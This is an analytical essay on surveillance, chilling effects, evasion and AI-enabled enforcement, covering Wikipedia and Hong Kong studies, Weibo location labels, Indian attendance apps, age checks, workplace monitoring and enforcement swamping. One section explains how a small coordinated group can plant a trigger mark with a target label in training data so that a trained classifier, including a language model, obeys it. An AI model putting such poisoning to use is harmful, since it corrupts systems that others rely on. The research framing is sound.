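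Daymude and colleagues conclude from the simulation that people should resist early, while the authority is still moderate, because preemptive self-censorship leads quickly to authoritarian control. Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026) quotes Forrest as saying that even small amounts of boldness were highly effective at delaying self-censorship. But each simulated person's boldness is fixed, so nobody chooses to become bolder early on. The runs show that bolder populations do better, which is a weaker claim. The paper's real-life examples are Green Dam, filtering software that China's government wanted on new computers in 2009, and Recall, a Microsoft feature that stores screenshots of what a user does. Public backlash delayed both, and both later returned in modified form. People complained loudly in each case, so these examples are weak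 evidence about quiet noncompliance.

### Evidence from Wikipedia and Hong Kong

Nobody has tested the model on data because, according to the Santa Fe Institute article, researchers cannot observe what people would have said without an authority. Instead, Daymude and colleagues point to cases that match the model's predictions. The two best documented come from studies of chilling effects, in which people hold back from lawful or harmless behaviour because they fear surveillance or punishment.

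In June 2013, newspapers revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden. To see whether the news changed what people read, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as "dirty bomb", over 32 months. Average monthly views fell from about 2.8 million before the revelations to 2.2 million afterwards. Without the article on Hamas, which had drawn far more traffic because of two wars in Gaza, views fell by just under 25% immediately after the revelations and then kept declining. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole dropped 15% in the same month, so only about 10 percentage points of the fall were specific to the sensitive articles.

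Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with 25 about domestic security agencies. Views of the first group immediately fell 26%, while views of the second did not change significantly. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the study counted only visits from desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. The move to phones may account for part of the long decline, but a gradual shift would not cause a sudden drop in only one group of articles.

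The study is more than a decade old, and it fits the model less well than it appears to. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and the government had not punished anyone for it. In the model, people whose behavior stays within what the authority tolerates do as they like, however closely it watches. The readers who stayed away must have suspected that their reading might count against them. This is consistent with the model, because its results still hold if people act on rough guesses about surveillance, tolerance and severity. But if people act on guesses, a state can deter them by exaggerating how much it sees.

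Hong Kong's national security law, which took effect on 30 June 2020, made "secession" and "subversion" crimes in broad and ambiguous terms. Police arrested at least 100 people under it in the first six months, and at least 24 of the arrests involved speech. In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Wang and Mayer (2022) found that Hong Kong users whose accounts were still public had deleted 34% of their 2019 tweets, compared with 15% in a random sample of Twitter users worldwide.

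That comparison overstates the effect of the law. Users in New York had deleted 29% of their 2019 tweets and those in Taipei 34%. Wang and Mayer suggest that Taiwanese people also had reason to be careful, since the law covers offences committed abroad, but this does not explain the deletions in New York. Their second result is stronger. They followed 1,500 Hong Kong users from 2019 to mid-2022 and found that tweets containing politically sensitive words fell steadily after the law passed and did not recover, while tweets about food, travel and entertainment stayed level. Part of the fall was probably inevitable, because the mass protests of 2019 had made political discussion unusually common. The sample also left out anyone who had deleted or locked their account by August 2022, and these people were presumably among the most frightened.

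Daymude and colleagues cite Hong Kong as a case of falling tolerance of dissent and increasingly severe punishment, though they wrongly date the protests to 2022–23. The case also fits their claim that an authority needs few punishments once most people have become cautious. In a city of more than seven million people, about 100 arrests in half a year coincided with a lasting change in what the city's Twitter users were willing to discuss.

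### Do people calculate?

Penney doubts that people make the kind of calculation the model relies on. His book *Chilling Effects* (2025) proposes a conformity theory instead. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, summarises the objection to deterrence theory, which is that most people do not know the law well and do not consistently weigh costs and benefits. Chen observes that passengers at a bus stop with no marked queue form a line anyway, and that those who push in risk a scolding even though they have broken no law.

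In an interview for Hendrix's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney explained that people under threat tend to hold back and follow their group, often without noticing. He said this tendency is stronger when people are being watched, are uncertain about the rules or the watching, are threatened personally, or face a powerful authority. Personal threats have the largest effect. He gave an example that combines several of these factors, in which US immigration agents tell protesters that they are now in a database. The protesters do not know what the database is for or whether it exists, and the agents can make their lives difficult.

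Both theories predict that surveillance makes people more cautious, so it is hard to choose between them using the Wikipedia and Hong Kong studies. They disagree about the effect of uncertainty. In the model, an unclear rule matters only if it raises people's estimate of the risk, while in Penney's theory confusion alone makes people withdraw. His theory explains the Wikipedia readers more easily. The model better explains the difference between census forms and children, because it accounts for how much people want what the rule forbids. People lose almost nothing by not reading an article about dirty bombs, or by staying quiet on Twitter if they care more about football. We can learn little from such cases about people who stand to lose a livelihood or a child by complying.

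Penney's theory also suggests that surveillance could make some people less compliant. He argues that people under observation conform to the group they identify with, so members of a hateful group may become more hateful. By the same logic, a driver whose neighbours all ignore the town's congestion charge might respond to new cameras by siding more firmly with her neighbours.

*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (Schneier on Security, 2026), an essay by Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier, applies these ideas to AI. They expect systems like "automated speed cameras, but on steroids" that could enforce any rule, identify offenders and fine them immediately. Mass surveillance used to be impersonal because no agency had enough staff to study everyone. AI lets a state address each person individually, which on Penney's account is the most chilling kind of threat. Schneier and Penney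 mention Lao Duan, a Chinese man who had failed to repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised his face at an intersection, and a nearby billboard displayed his name, his ID number and a message that he was untrustworthy.

The essay's most important argument concerns rules that people later come to see as wrong. Most people once considered same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana immoral, and both were illegal. They became acceptable while still illegal, and then legal in many places. During the middle stage, people had to be able to break the law and show others that it did no harm. Schneier and Penney argue that this stage cannot happen if AI enforces every rule at once, and that social progress then becomes impossible. That goes too far, since legislatures and courts can change laws that nobody is breaking. But losing this stage would still do harm, and the harm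 would be hardest to see where enforcement worked best, because nobody would know which rules people would have come to reject.

### Other people

In April 2022 Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, started showing each user's province, or country if the user was abroad, beside every comment. The stated aim was to curb misinformation and foreign interference. To see how users responded, Yang and Xu (2025), in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism*, collected comments under 165 government and media accounts about every five minutes, before censors could delete most of them.

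Overseas users, the supposed targets, did not withdraw. Domestic users mostly stopped commenting on events in other provinces, and their comments on such posts fell from an average of 6.1 to 0.4 per post. Much of the criticism had come from these outsiders. Yang and Xu reason that users who feared the state would have been most careful about their home province, where local officials could reach them, but comments on home provinces soon recovered. Meanwhile, replies mocking people's regions rose sharply. Other users punished the critics, and the state gained a quieter comment section without having to punish anyone. The model cannot produce this result because it leaves out people who support the authority or do its work.

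Yang and Xu looked only at official and media accounts, so they could not tell whether critics had gone elsewhere. Li, Xu and Guo (2026), in *Location, Location, Reaction*, compared more than 160,000 comments from before and after the same change. Negative sentiment fell under government accounts but rose under non-government accounts, particularly where users reposted messages. For some users, surveillance provoked a backlash or moved their criticism to places where officials were less likely to see it. An authority that judged the policy by the comments on its own pages would have overestimated its success. In the model, punishment and surveillance never make people angrier or bolder, and people cannot take their criticism elsewhere.

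In preliminary work on social influence, Daymude and colleagues let people move towards the average desired dissent or boldness of those around them. Because bold dissenters were rare, averaging usually made them more cautious instead of spreading their defiance. The outcome might differ if people joined in only after seeing enough others do so, as many theories of protest assume.

### From dissent to noncompliance

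The model is about expressing dissent, and its results change for quiet noncompliance. A critic wants others to notice her, so her stronger statements are easier to detect. Someone who evades a rule quietly wants to stay hidden, so the relationship in the observation formula can reverse, with greater effort lowering her risk. For example, a driver who registers her car at a cousin's address is harder to catch than one who just drives past the camera. Better cameras may not reduce the first driver's ability to evade at all, because they do not correct the address.

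Open noncompliance fits the model better. Cameras always detect open evaders, so their surveillance rate is 1 and only boldness and severity matter. More surveillance cannot deter them further, but harsher or more certain punishment can, although the model assumes that every observed offence is punished. When many people evade openly, many observed offences can go unpunished, and the policy that ends all dissent works only if everyone believes the threat.

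Unlike the authority in the model, real systems sometimes punish the wrong person, and each mistake slightly reduces the benefit of complying. A driver who has already been fined for journeys she never made has less to lose by not paying the fines she does owe.

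## Withholding and falsifying the data that control depends on

The town that charges drivers to enter its centre depends on those drivers for much of its data. People who object to such a system can withhold data, avoid its sensors, supply false data, or change the behaviour it measures. A muddy plate leaves a gap in the town's records, while a car registered at a cousin's address leaves an entry that looks complete but is wrong. If a driver parks just outside the boundary and walks in, the record is accurate, but officials would be wrong to conclude from it that she drives less.

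Officials can count missing entries, as the Dutch and German census offices did, but they may mistake a well-made false entry for compliance. A false entry helps the evader at once, but a single evader does little harm to the system. Even if 3% of the town's 50,000 drivers give false addresses, the town can still bill the other 48,500, and its traffic figures barely change. Hidden evasion leaves the authority without reliable data only if a great many people do it, or if a few people can spoil the data about everyone else.

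### When a measure becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, which people now usually shorten to "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target". Computer scientists study a version of this called strategic classification, in which people change the data about themselves that a classifier uses. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "fraud" and "not fraud".

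*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example. Children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school could choose its pupils by counting the books at home. Once parents learn this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The count is still accurate, but it no longer predicts much about how well the child will do at school.

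A school that expects this can plan for it. In the model, the school publishes its rule, and each family then decides whether to change its data. Acceptance is worth 1 to a family and rejection −1, so a family will pay anything less than 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. If each book costs 0.02, a family will buy up to 99 books to get in. Suppose the school wants households that already owned at least 100 books. If it sets the bar at 100, a family with one book can buy 99 more and get in. If it sets the bar at 199, a family with 100 books buys 99 more and gets in, but a family with 99 would have to spend the full 2 and doesn't. The school then admits exactly the households it wanted, even though many of the numbers it receives are inflated.

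Gaming therefore doesn't make the data useless to an authority that knows what the gaming costs. The paper proves that an authority can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of costs, including those in the bookshelf example. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable.

Raising the bar in anticipation of gaming hurts honest people. A family that owns 150 books and buys no more would have got in under the old bar but fails under the new one. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this kind of harm the "social burden" and studies how it falls on different groups. The town would impose the same sort of burden if it responded to false addresses by making every driver bring a rent contract to the town hall.

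*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya that measured how much predictive performance a model loses when people game it. The 1,557 participants had a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. Some could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners, and others could earn money if it guessed that they were intelligent. When participants learned the details of how the app made its guesses, a standard model lost 23% of its predictive performance on average. A model that gave less weight to easily faked behaviour lost about 8%. People found it easier to change the calls and texts they sent than the ones they received, and easier to change an average than a more complicated statistic.

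Participants in Kenya were trying to earn small rewards, and people who fear the police might try harder. But the experiment suggests that a state has two defences that a school may not. It can keep its rules secret, and it can rely on data that people cannot easily change, such as who calls them.

### Small groups that can steer a model

Many classifiers learn from records produced by the people they judge, so a small group acting together can affect far more than its own members' results. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) models a group that agrees on how its members will alter their own data before a company trains a classifier on it. The members add a mark to their records, such as a hidden watermark in a video or an odd character in a résumé, and give every marked record the same target label, such as "highly qualified". The group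 succeeds if the trained classifier then gives that label to anybody's record that carries the mark.

For a classifier that fits its training data as well as possible, the success rate S has a guaranteed minimum:

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi\,\Delta$$

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is the share of ordinary records that carry the mark by chance. Δ measures how strongly those ordinary records point to another label over the target, on a scale from 0 to 1.

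When the classifier processes a marked record, the only useful evidence is the other marked records it has seen. The group therefore has to outweigh only the ordinary records that happen to share its mark. For example, a group might control 125 of 25,000 records, or 0.5%, with Δ at 0.5. If one ordinary record in 10,000 carries the mark, the group has to outweigh two or three records, and the formula guarantees a success rate of 99%. If one ordinary record in 100 carries the mark, the group has to outweigh about 249, and the guaranteed rate drops to almost zero. The rarity of the mark matters more than the size of the group. The guarantee also weakens if the company's classifier is a poor fit to its data, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in August 2024.

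They tested the idea on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a language model to tag each résumé with up to ten computing skills, and the simulated group inserted a small dash after every 20 words. When the group could also change the skill tags on its own résumés, it controlled the model's output by altering fewer than 125 résumés out of 25,000. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, and even then it could reliably get the skill onto the model's list but not to the top. The more thoroughly the company trained its model, the fewer résumés the group needed to alter.

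Groups can also try to make a classifier ignore something, such as a sensitive personal characteristic, which is closer to what people under surveillance might want. Members label each record as if the characteristic were unknown, so they need to control the labels and know a good deal about everyone else's data.

All this depends on agreement, which quiet noncompliance lacks by definition. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with some group members misunderstanding their instructions and using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong place. In some conditions, such mistakes cut the success rate from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and 10% of its members making mistakes did better than a group twice as large with 40% making mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*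 (2026) extends the theory to several groups with different aims and strategies, and lets each group calculate its chances of success with only partial knowledge of what the others are doing. That is closer to real life, but each group in the theory still acts on a common plan.

A group that withholds or falsifies data also needs an organiser to recruit or subsidise its first members, because each new member loses by joining until the group is fairly successful. Hardt and colleagues consider a person who would bear a cost c by joining and would receive a fraction γ of the benefit without joining. Joining is worthwhile only if the group's success rate is already above c/(1 − γ). With a cost of 0.3 and half of the benefit going to bystanders, that threshold is 0.6.

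The method usually fails against a state for a simpler reason. The guarantee assumes that the training data include the group's records. As α shrinks towards zero, the subtracted term grows without limit and the formula guarantees nothing. A police force typically buys a face-recognition model already trained on other people's photographs. Even if all the drivers in the town agreed on a mark, a number-plate reader trained elsewhere would learn nothing from it. Xinjiang's police platform relies on simple rules written by officials, so it has hardly any trained model for a group to influence.

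Some state systems do learn from local records. A welfare office that regularly retrained its fraud detector on recent claims would be more exposed to this tactic. But claimants control only what they write on the form, and the office decides which cases to label as fraud. The résumé experiment suggests that people who cannot change the labels need many more participants to achieve even a weaker effect. Officials could also read the instructions telling people which mark to use, and treat that mark as a sign of fraud.

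### Attendance photographs in India

India guarantees rural households a set number of days of paid work each year on public projects such as roads and ponds. The government replaced the programme's founding law in December 2025, and the programme is now called VB-G RAM G. Supervisors at each site photograph the workers with an app, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS), which adds the time and place. The photographs are supposed to stop officials and contractors from claiming wages for people who never turned up.

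Many of the photographs the app collected were worthless. In July 2025 the rural development ministry complained that supervisors were uploading irrelevant pictures and photographs of other photographs, and told village councils to check every image. A year later, officials detected over 200,000 duplicated photographs in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district, according to webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026), which describes suspected irregularities worth tens of millions of rupees in one part of the district. The app may accept a reused picture on the day, but the picture stays on file, so officials can detect the reuse later by comparing it with the others.

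In response, the rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, launched a new version of the app on 23 October 2026. India Education Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026) describes it as security-focused. The Hindi newspaper Jagran, in *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026), links the upgrade to AI-based face verification and promises in its headline that real workers will no longer lose their earnings.

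Less than two weeks later, the opposition Congress party claimed that fraudsters were using cloned copies of the app. webindia123's *How much sin BJP left to commit in name of Ram?* (2026) reported that the party's general secretary, Jairam Ramesh, said the clones had recorded fake attendance in two districts of Uttar Pradesh. The accusation does not show that the clones defeated the new version, since the fraud may have begun before the upgrade. By the end of November, officials in Rampur, another district of the state, had increased their monitoring of 113,000 registered workers. Jagran's *VB G-Ram G में फर्जीवाड़े का नया तरीका!* (2026) notes that Rampur had found no cases of its own.

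The Indian case is good evidence that false data can spoil a large monitoring system, but poor evidence that ordinary people can use it to resist control. The supervisors hold the phones, and the reports from Jaisalmer and Uttar Pradesh do not establish that labourers faked anything. Labourers who do turn up may lose out when somebody claims wages for absent workers. The response to such fraud can also hurt them, because an honest worker whose face the app fails to recognise could lose a day's pay.

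Electoral competition has so far pushed the government towards more checking. Uttar Pradesh is due to elect a new state assembly in early 2027, and The New Indian Express' *'How many sins in Lord Ram's name?'* (2026) reports that Congress accused the governing Bharatiya Janata Party of repeatedly allowing fake attendance. A party that makes this accusation is asking for a system that catches more fraud, even if it dislikes the app.

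### Age checks in Britain and Australia

Since 25 July 2025, British law has required pornography sites, and other services that carry the most harmful material, to check that their users are adults. The obvious way to avoid the checks is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. According to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, about 650,000 people a day used VPN apps before the checks began. The number rose above 1.4 million in mid-August and fell to about 900,000 by November. These totals do not separate children from adults who did not want to give a pornography site their identification. VPNs are legal, so the users had broken no rule.

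Ofcom pursued companies rather than users through its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025), which it opened six months before the main duties took effect. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced checks. Later that month Ofcom began investigating whether the checks used by Aylo, the company that runs Pornhub, were good enough. Fixing one website's checks affects all its visitors at once, so a regulator that can do this has little need to find the individuals who got past the old ones.

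Australia went further and applied the method to social media. Since 10 December 2025, the largest platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The law punishes platforms, not children or their parents. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

More than eight in ten Australian teenagers were still using social media three months into the country's ban, according to a report by its online safety regulator, eSafety, covered in The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) reported that a British study found a similar figure, 85%, for those aged 12 to 15. Children may have misremembered or exaggerated in both surveys, but the results agree. The number of closed accounts had become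 a target in Goodhart's sense, since platforms can close millions of accounts while most of their owners keep using social media.

Children's ingenuity does not explain all of this. A survey six months into the ban by the research company Pureprofile found that 78% of under-16s still had access to social media. Only 31% had ever had their face scanned to estimate their age, and close to half of those said they could pass as older than 16, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). So about 15% of all the children had got past a scan, and 69% had never faced one. Some had moved to services outside the ban, such as Discord and YouTube Kids. Because most of the children were never scanned, the results reflect the platforms' willingness to enforce the ban more than the public's willingness to obey it.

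The result was still much weaker enforcement, the second of the four strengths defined earlier, and the government did not withdraw the ban. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conceded in June 2026 that too many children were on social media and that the ban was too easy to avoid. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, reported that the government wanted tougher enforcement. After the eSafety report at the end of July, ministers defended the ban by comparing it with minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). On that view, a law can be worthwhile even if many teenagers break it, because it changes what parents and companies see as normal. A government that thinks this way can keep a rule in place despite a great deal of evasion.

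Courts and elections did little to change this. In late 2025, two teenagers backed by a campaign group, and separately Reddit, asked Australia's High Court to strike down the law as an unjustified limit on political communication. The ban was still in force the following July. The main opposition had voted for it in 2024, so the election of May 2025 gave voters little chance to reject it. In Britain, a Conservative government passed the Online Safety Act and a Labour government put its age checks into force. Reform UK promised in July 2025 to repeal the act, so a future election could remove the age checks, which VPN use has not done.

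Meanwhile, the British government is planning its own ban for under-16s, with a stricter standard than Australia's. It asked Ofcom to define "highly effective" checks at 16. In *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), Ofcom accepted four methods, down from seven for checks at 18: photo ID matching, digital identity services, bank data, and facial age estimation. *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), an article on the VPN comparison site VPNLab, points out that all four either use photo ID or fall back on it. About 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 in the UK have neither a passport nor a driving licence, and many would probably have to get one.

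*UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that many adults will have to prove their age too. To keep out children who would game a weak check, the government imposes a stricter one on everyone, including people who are plainly entitled to pass. Through the platforms, it also gets a much more reliable link between accounts and real people than it would have needed if children had obeyed the weaker rule. TechRadar's *Three years after the Online Safety Act* raised the possibility that VPNs will also come under pressure. Russia has closed off alternatives more harshly by restricting foreign messaging apps.

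### Monitored workers

Studies of offices and warehouses show more closely how people evade constant monitoring, because workers there have fewer ways to avoid being watched than teenagers with phones do. In *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2025) analysed 200 Reddit posts about workplace surveillance and interviewed ten people from six countries. Some of the workers had software that recorded their mouse movements, took screenshots, or inferred their mood from their voice.

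The title comes from a post about productivity targets, not evasion. The poster explained that employers compare each worker with the average and discipline the slow ones. Everyone then cuts corners to speed up, which raises the average they all have to beat, so workers lose by complying. One interviewee deliberately slowed down because she had noticed that finishing early brought her more work. Simulated activity could make the problem worse, since the software counts it as work and managers may include it in the next target.

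Workers' views of evasion were more mixed, but most were pessimistic. They hid from cameras, faked activity, worked slowly, or told managers that the webcam had broken. Two interviewees said their tricks had worked and nobody had caught them. Others had no way to switch off the monitoring, and a poster from a call centre thought the only escape was to quit, which was the tactic posters suggested most often. Sum and colleagues conclude that reliance on such individual tactics reflects how little power and protection these workers have.

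Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and people who are angry about surveillance are more likely to post about it or volunteer for an interview. The posts date from 2019 to 2022, before the latest AI tools. But the study gives a plausible account of how room for evasion shrinks. A worker monitored in one way can shift to behaviour that isn't monitored, but each additional sensor leaves her fewer such options. Software errors can have the same effect. One customer service worker said software had wrongly flagged her as angry three times in a single call, so supervisors reviewed her calls, which led to more surveillance.

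People who quit their jobs stop providing data to the employer altogether and can look for work with less monitoring, but citizens cannot opt out of a police database.

### When absence becomes evidence

Whether people can safely withhold data depends on how many others lack it for innocent reasons. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, illustrate this with American college admissions. Some applicants take two entrance tests and report only the better score. Others take only one, perhaps because their school required it. The college cannot tell the two groups apart, so applicants who hide a bad score can pass for those who never had a second one. If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could reject anyone who left a score out, and nobody would gain by hiding one.

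Withholding data may not keep protecting people, even when others lack the data for innocent reasons. In one of the paper's examples, the college would like to accept applicants who report only a high score on the second test. If it did, people with a low score on the first test would hide it and get in too. The college makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting everyone who reports only the second test, including the honest applicants.

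The same reasoning applies to police who look for people without smartphones. As devices and apps become universal, going without them becomes more revealing. Imagine a city of 100,000 adults where 5,000 have no smartphone because they are old or poor, and 50 have given theirs up to avoid being tracked. If police question everyone without a phone, about one person in a hundred will be an evader. If phones become so common that only 50 people lack one for innocent reasons, half of those questioned will be evaders, although the evaders have done nothing differently.

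Xinjiang's police adopted this approach. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the phone app that officials there use to send information to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the system that picks out people for investigation. It found that giving up a smartphone could count as suspicious, as could using a phone registered to somebody else, avoiding one's front door, or having little to do with the neighbours. People who withdrew to avoid surveillance could therefore be flagged for investigation.

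AI-enabled control does not require an accurate classifier. Evaders can hide among innocent people only if the state wants to avoid punishing the innocent. A college loses good students when it rejects honest applicants, and a democratic police force might face lawsuits over thousands of pointless interrogations, but authorities that detained people on a very large scale evidently regarded mistakes as acceptable.

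Outsiders know less about how the platform has worked since. In December 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture in Xinjiang, whom the authorities had detained after the platform flagged them. Most had done nothing illegal. The list covered 2016 to 2018, so it confirmed the earlier account but did not update it. Journalists who visited in 2021 saw fewer checkpoints and less visible policing, but officials still restricted their movements. The 2026 comparison of six systems by Sania and colleagues does not establish whether police still treat a missing phone as they did in 2019.

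In principle, 20,000 more adults in the imaginary city could make the absence of phone data uninformative again by leaving their phones at home, which would hide the 50 evaders. But the first few hundred to do so would stand out, and they would be asking others to take a risk for them. One person can hide in a crowd that already exists, but people trying to create one need some way of knowing that others will join them. A state that monitors their phones is well placed to stop them finding out.

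## Overloading enforcement

A crowd can protect people even when the state sees everyone in it, because the state may be unable to punish them all. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, called this enforcement swamping. *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), which he wrote with Beau Kilmer, models an authority that can impose only a limited number of punishments, so each extra violator lowers the risk to all the others. Kleiman illustrated the idea with two classrooms in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In a well-behaved class, the teacher can focus on the one child who throws a spitball. In an unruly class, she is busy breaking up a fight, so the spitball-thrower gets away with it and other children learn that they can too. The same children and teacher could end up either way, depending on the first few minutes.

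### Two stable outcomes

Suppose that 10,000 people live under a rule. Each of them gains 1 by breaking it and loses 5 if punished, and the authority can impose 500 sanctions in a given period. If the authority chooses at random among the violators it detects, each violator's risk of punishment is roughly

$$p = \min\left(d,\ \frac{500}{V}\right)$$

where d is the probability that the authority detects a violation and V is the number of violators. Breaking the rule pays if 5p is less than 1, which means a risk below 20%.

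This example assumes for now that the authority detects every violation. If 1,000 people break the rule, each has a 50% risk of punishment and expects to lose 2.5 in order to gain 1. Some of them give up, which raises the risk for the rest, and soon nobody is breaking the rule. If 4,000 people break it, each has a 12.5% risk and expects to lose only 0.625 for the same gain, so others join in until all 10,000 are doing it and the risk is down to 5%. The tipping point is 2,500 violators, where the risk is 20% and the expected loss equals the gain. Below that number violations fall to zero, and above it they spread to everyone. Once either happens, nobody gains by changing course alone.

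If the authority detects fewer than a fifth of violations, the risk of punishment is too small to deter even a lone violator, so compliance cannot last. Better cameras can therefore make a previously unenforceable rule enforceable. But when all 10,000 people are already breaking the rule, raising detection from 30% to 100% does not increase their risk of punishment, because the authority can still impose only 500 sanctions.

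More sanctions would change the outcome. The tipping point in this example is always five times the enforcement capacity, so an authority with 1,000 sanctions can maintain the rule against up to 5,000 violators. Once capacity passes 2,000, each person's risk of punishment is above 20% even if everybody violates, so widespread violation can no longer last. The authority then ends up punishing nobody, whereas with 500 sanctions it punished 500 people in every period without restoring compliance. Once people are obeying the rule again, 500 sanctions are enough to maintain it, so the authority can give up the extra capacity. With 500 sanctions, a harsher penalty could have the same effect, but the loss from punishment would have to rise from 5 to more than 20.

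*When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman 2005), an earlier report for the US Justice Department, makes the same argument about a car park where 1,000 commuters park illegally and one warden can write 100 tickets a day. After a crackdown has restored order, the commuters could overwhelm the warden again by all parking illegally on the same day. But unless they coordinate, they will test the new regime one at a time, and each will get a ticket. People who evade quietly face the same problem because they do not coordinate. In the example above, 2,000 people who broke the rule together would each face a 25% risk and regret it, without any way of knowing that another 500 people would have been enough to make breaking it worthwhile.

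Violation can still spread without coordination if some people want it much more than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 gain 6 from breaking the rule, 2,000 gain 3, and the rest gain 1. The first group will break the rule even if punishment is certain. With 1,000 violators, the risk of punishment falls to 50% and the expected loss to 2.5, so the next 2,000 join. With 3,000 violators, the expected loss falls to 0.83, and everyone else follows. Whether overloading can start without coordination depends on how many people care enough to go first.

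A newer model casts some doubt on the theory. In *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (2026), people imitate one another, and taxes from those who comply can fund action against those who cheat. Tipping points appear only if that money pays for something that changes people's incentives, such as a sanction. A budget fixed in absolute terms never creates one, whereas Kleiman's warden has a fixed budget and does face a tipping point. The likeliest explanation is that the warden can give each offender less attention as offenders multiply. That fairly describes police officers too, but a program that checks and fines everyone at once may not be spread thin, so the newer model may describe it better.

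Governments can also track the number of evaders and act before it reaches the tipping point. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models a government that chooses when to repress a growing protest. The government delays repression only while punishment would still deter people, which limits how large the protest can get. If participants know the protest's size only roughly, the government may wait longer to keep them uncertain, and can miscalculate by letting the protest grow too large for threats to work. Unorganised evasion resembles this case, since evaders seldom know how many others there are.

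### Punishing people in order

Swamping depends on the authority treating all violators alike. Kleiman illustrates this with two people, Al and Bob, who each face a $10 cost for obeying a rule and a $15 penalty if punished for breaking it. The authority can punish only one person per round. If it picks at random, each expects to pay $7.50 by violating as long as the other does too, so both violate. If the authority instead announces that it will punish Al when both violate, Al complies. Bob is then the only possible target, so he complies too, without the authority adding capacity or punishing anyone.

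The same method works for 10,000 people. The authority could publish a list of them and promise to punish violators in order from the top. The first 500 people know that the authority has a sanction for each of them, so they comply, which leaves the sanctions available to deter the next 500, and so on. People who very strongly want to violate, like the 1,000 who gain 6, would use up the sanctions without being deterred. The authority could still deter everyone else by placing these people at the bottom of the list, but its most defiant subjects would then have the lowest priority for punishment.

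The list works only if the authority can identify each violator and make each person understand her place on it. A warden could once do this in a car park, by starting from the front row, but not across a city. Face recognition and automatic messages make it feasible for a whole population, and this is probably the most important way AI weakens the protection violators get from their numbers. The state can single people out, so violators no longer all face the same chance of being caught.

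Evidence that concentrated enforcement works on real people is mixed. Kleiman pointed to HOPE, a programme in Hawaii that jailed people on probation briefly but promptly whenever they failed a drug test. An early trial in Honolulu found large falls in drug use and new arrests, but a later trial at four mainland sites found little difference in reoffending. Real offenders also do not always respond to expected gains and penalties. Kleiman calculated that, on average, an American burglary in 2001 earned the burglar less than $300 and led to 36 days behind bars. Burglars carried on, partly because roughly 19 out of 20 burglaries led to no prison term. He concluded that swift and certain penalties deter people better than severe and unlikely ones. Software can deliver small penalties swiftly and with near certainty.

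An authority can sometimes enforce a rule with threats alone. If more than 7,500 of the 10,000 people believe a false announcement that it will punish every violator, fewer than 2,500 remain, and 500 sanctions are enough to deter them, which makes the announcement true. Kleiman warned that a threat not carried out makes later threats less credible, so a government that boasts about its cameras risks a lot of credibility when people see violators go unpunished.

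### The calibration dilemma

A state also has to decide whom to punish, and software that looks for suspicious people makes mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that these mistakes put rulers in a "calibration dilemma". A low cut-off for risk scores flags many innocent people, who become angry and learn that obedience does not keep them safe, while a high one misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to alternate between the two, tightening until people protest and then loosening abruptly. Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid restrictions in 2022.

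The problem is worst when the people the state is looking for are rare. If a system that classifies 99% of people correctly screens a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will probably catch all ten. It will also flag 1% of the rest, which is about 10,000 people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a threat. If each officer can look into two cases a day, 20 officers need a working year to get through the list. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that this kind of human checking creates a backlog and removes the speed that made the software attractive.

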